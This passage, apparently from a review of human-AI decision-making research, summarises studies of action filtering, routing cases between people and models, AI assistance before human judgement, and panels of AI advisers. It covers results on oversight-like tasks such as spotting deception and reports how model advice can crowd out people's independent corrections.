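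The system starts with an AI agent's score for every action, rescaled so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It keeps every action whose score is within a margin ε of the best. If four actions score 1, 0.93, 0.7 and 0, a margin of 0.1 leaves the player two options and a margin of 0.4 leaves three. With a margin of 1 she can choose any action, and with a margin near 0 the agent in effect chooses for her.

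The system finds the right margin by trying several values with real players, discarding ranges that give poor results and testing the remaining ones more finely. To make this search efficient, it adds a small random amount to the score of every action except the best. A small change in the margin can then cause only a small change in the average result, so each trial also helps estimate the results for nearby values.

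Players with the shortened lists scored about 30% better than players without help and more than 2% better than the agent alone, even though the agent was far better than unaided players. This is complementarity in a sequence of decisions, where following an agent's advice only some of the time can easily do harm. The system sets its margin using the results of whole games, which accounts for what people do at later steps.

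The improvement over the agent is small, however, and the method takes authority away from the user, who can't override the model if it has removed the right option. A doctor who knows about an allergy missing from the file might find that every treatment left on her list is unsafe. Tuning the margin also requires many trials in which some people work with bad settings. That is acceptable in a game, but a hospital would need a realistic simulation or a very cautious trial.

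### Sending each case to the person or the model

A routing system assigns each case to either a person or the model. In *learning to defer*, the system trains on cases that both people and a model have answered, and learns to predict which of them should handle a new one. Simpler rules use confidence, for example by letting the model decide when its stated confidence is above some threshold and sending the other cases to a person. The routing system, rather than the user, then determines when to rely on the model.

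*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence rules on questions about specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, scored 68.9%, and the majority answer of a few lay participants scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, which is about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to establish a difference of that size.

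People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router would have gained much more. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The second study used tasks on which people and models were about equally accurate, so there was more to gain from routing each item to one or the other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks resembled the work of overseeing AI systems, such as spotting lies or unsafe plans. Committees of three people scored 62.5% and a version of Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so perfect routing would have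 scored 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tested actual routers on 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. They also trained programs to predict a smaller model's errors from its internal activity, which they could access, but found no consistent gain.

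They also tested whether AI assistance could improve the human answers before routing. One method showed people Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The other used Google's Gemini to split each task into parts, fill in the high-confidence answers and leave the rest to the person.

| Committee's score | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
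| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items, parts filled in by Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people no longer gave many of the answers that could have corrected the model. With Sonnet's suggestions, even a perfect router could have reached only about 72%, instead of 78%. On two of the tasks, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. In one task, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work.

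The study compared separate sets of ratings without isolating the effect of assistance, so it did not establish that assistance caused these losses. Xu and colleagues found a milder pattern on questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the improvement was clear only where the model was right. Splitting the task into parts failed completely on deception, because the model's questions were about the surface topic of a conversation, such as gardening, rather than whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

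Both studies used lay participants, and specialists might correct more of a model's errors. The results still give a practical reason to collect people's answers before showing them the model's, as the confirmation tree does. A person's independent answer is most valuable where it differs from the model's, and seeing the model's answer first can remove that difference.

### Several AI advisers

A user can get several recommendations instead of one and see whether they agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 of their 348 participants one, three or five AI advisers for 50 yes-or-no predictions. Some participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend, and others whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Each adviser was a small prediction program that was right exactly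 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put its reasons into words.

On two of the tasks, participants with three advisers did better than those with one. They averaged 73.7% on the income task, compared with 70.6%. On the dating task their median score was 68%, compared with 64%, though anyone who had copied a single adviser throughout would have scored 70%. The reoffending task showed no significant difference. Participants with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task.

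Unanimous panels influenced people most. The table covers cases where the participant initially disagreed with most of a three-member panel.

| Task | Right advice accepted, split panel → unanimous | Wrong advice accepted, split panel → unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% → 90% | 40% → 79% |
| Reoffending | 31% → 54% | 25% → 58% |
| Dating | 37% → 59% | 35% → 68% |

When the advisers on the panel agreed, people became more likely to accept their advice, but by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so agreement did little to help people tell right advice from wrong. People were much more likely to keep their own right answer when a single adviser dissented. With five advisers, a four-to-one split improved accuracy over people's first answers, but a three-to-two split did not. Some participants described disagreement as confusing.

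Each combination of task and panel size had only about 30 people. All the advisers on a task had learned from the same data, which made them less independent. Commercial language models have a similar problem. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more closely correlated with each other than either model's were with people's. On the held-out test items, someone who always chose correctly between the two models would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for someone who always chose correctly between one model and a committee of unaided people.
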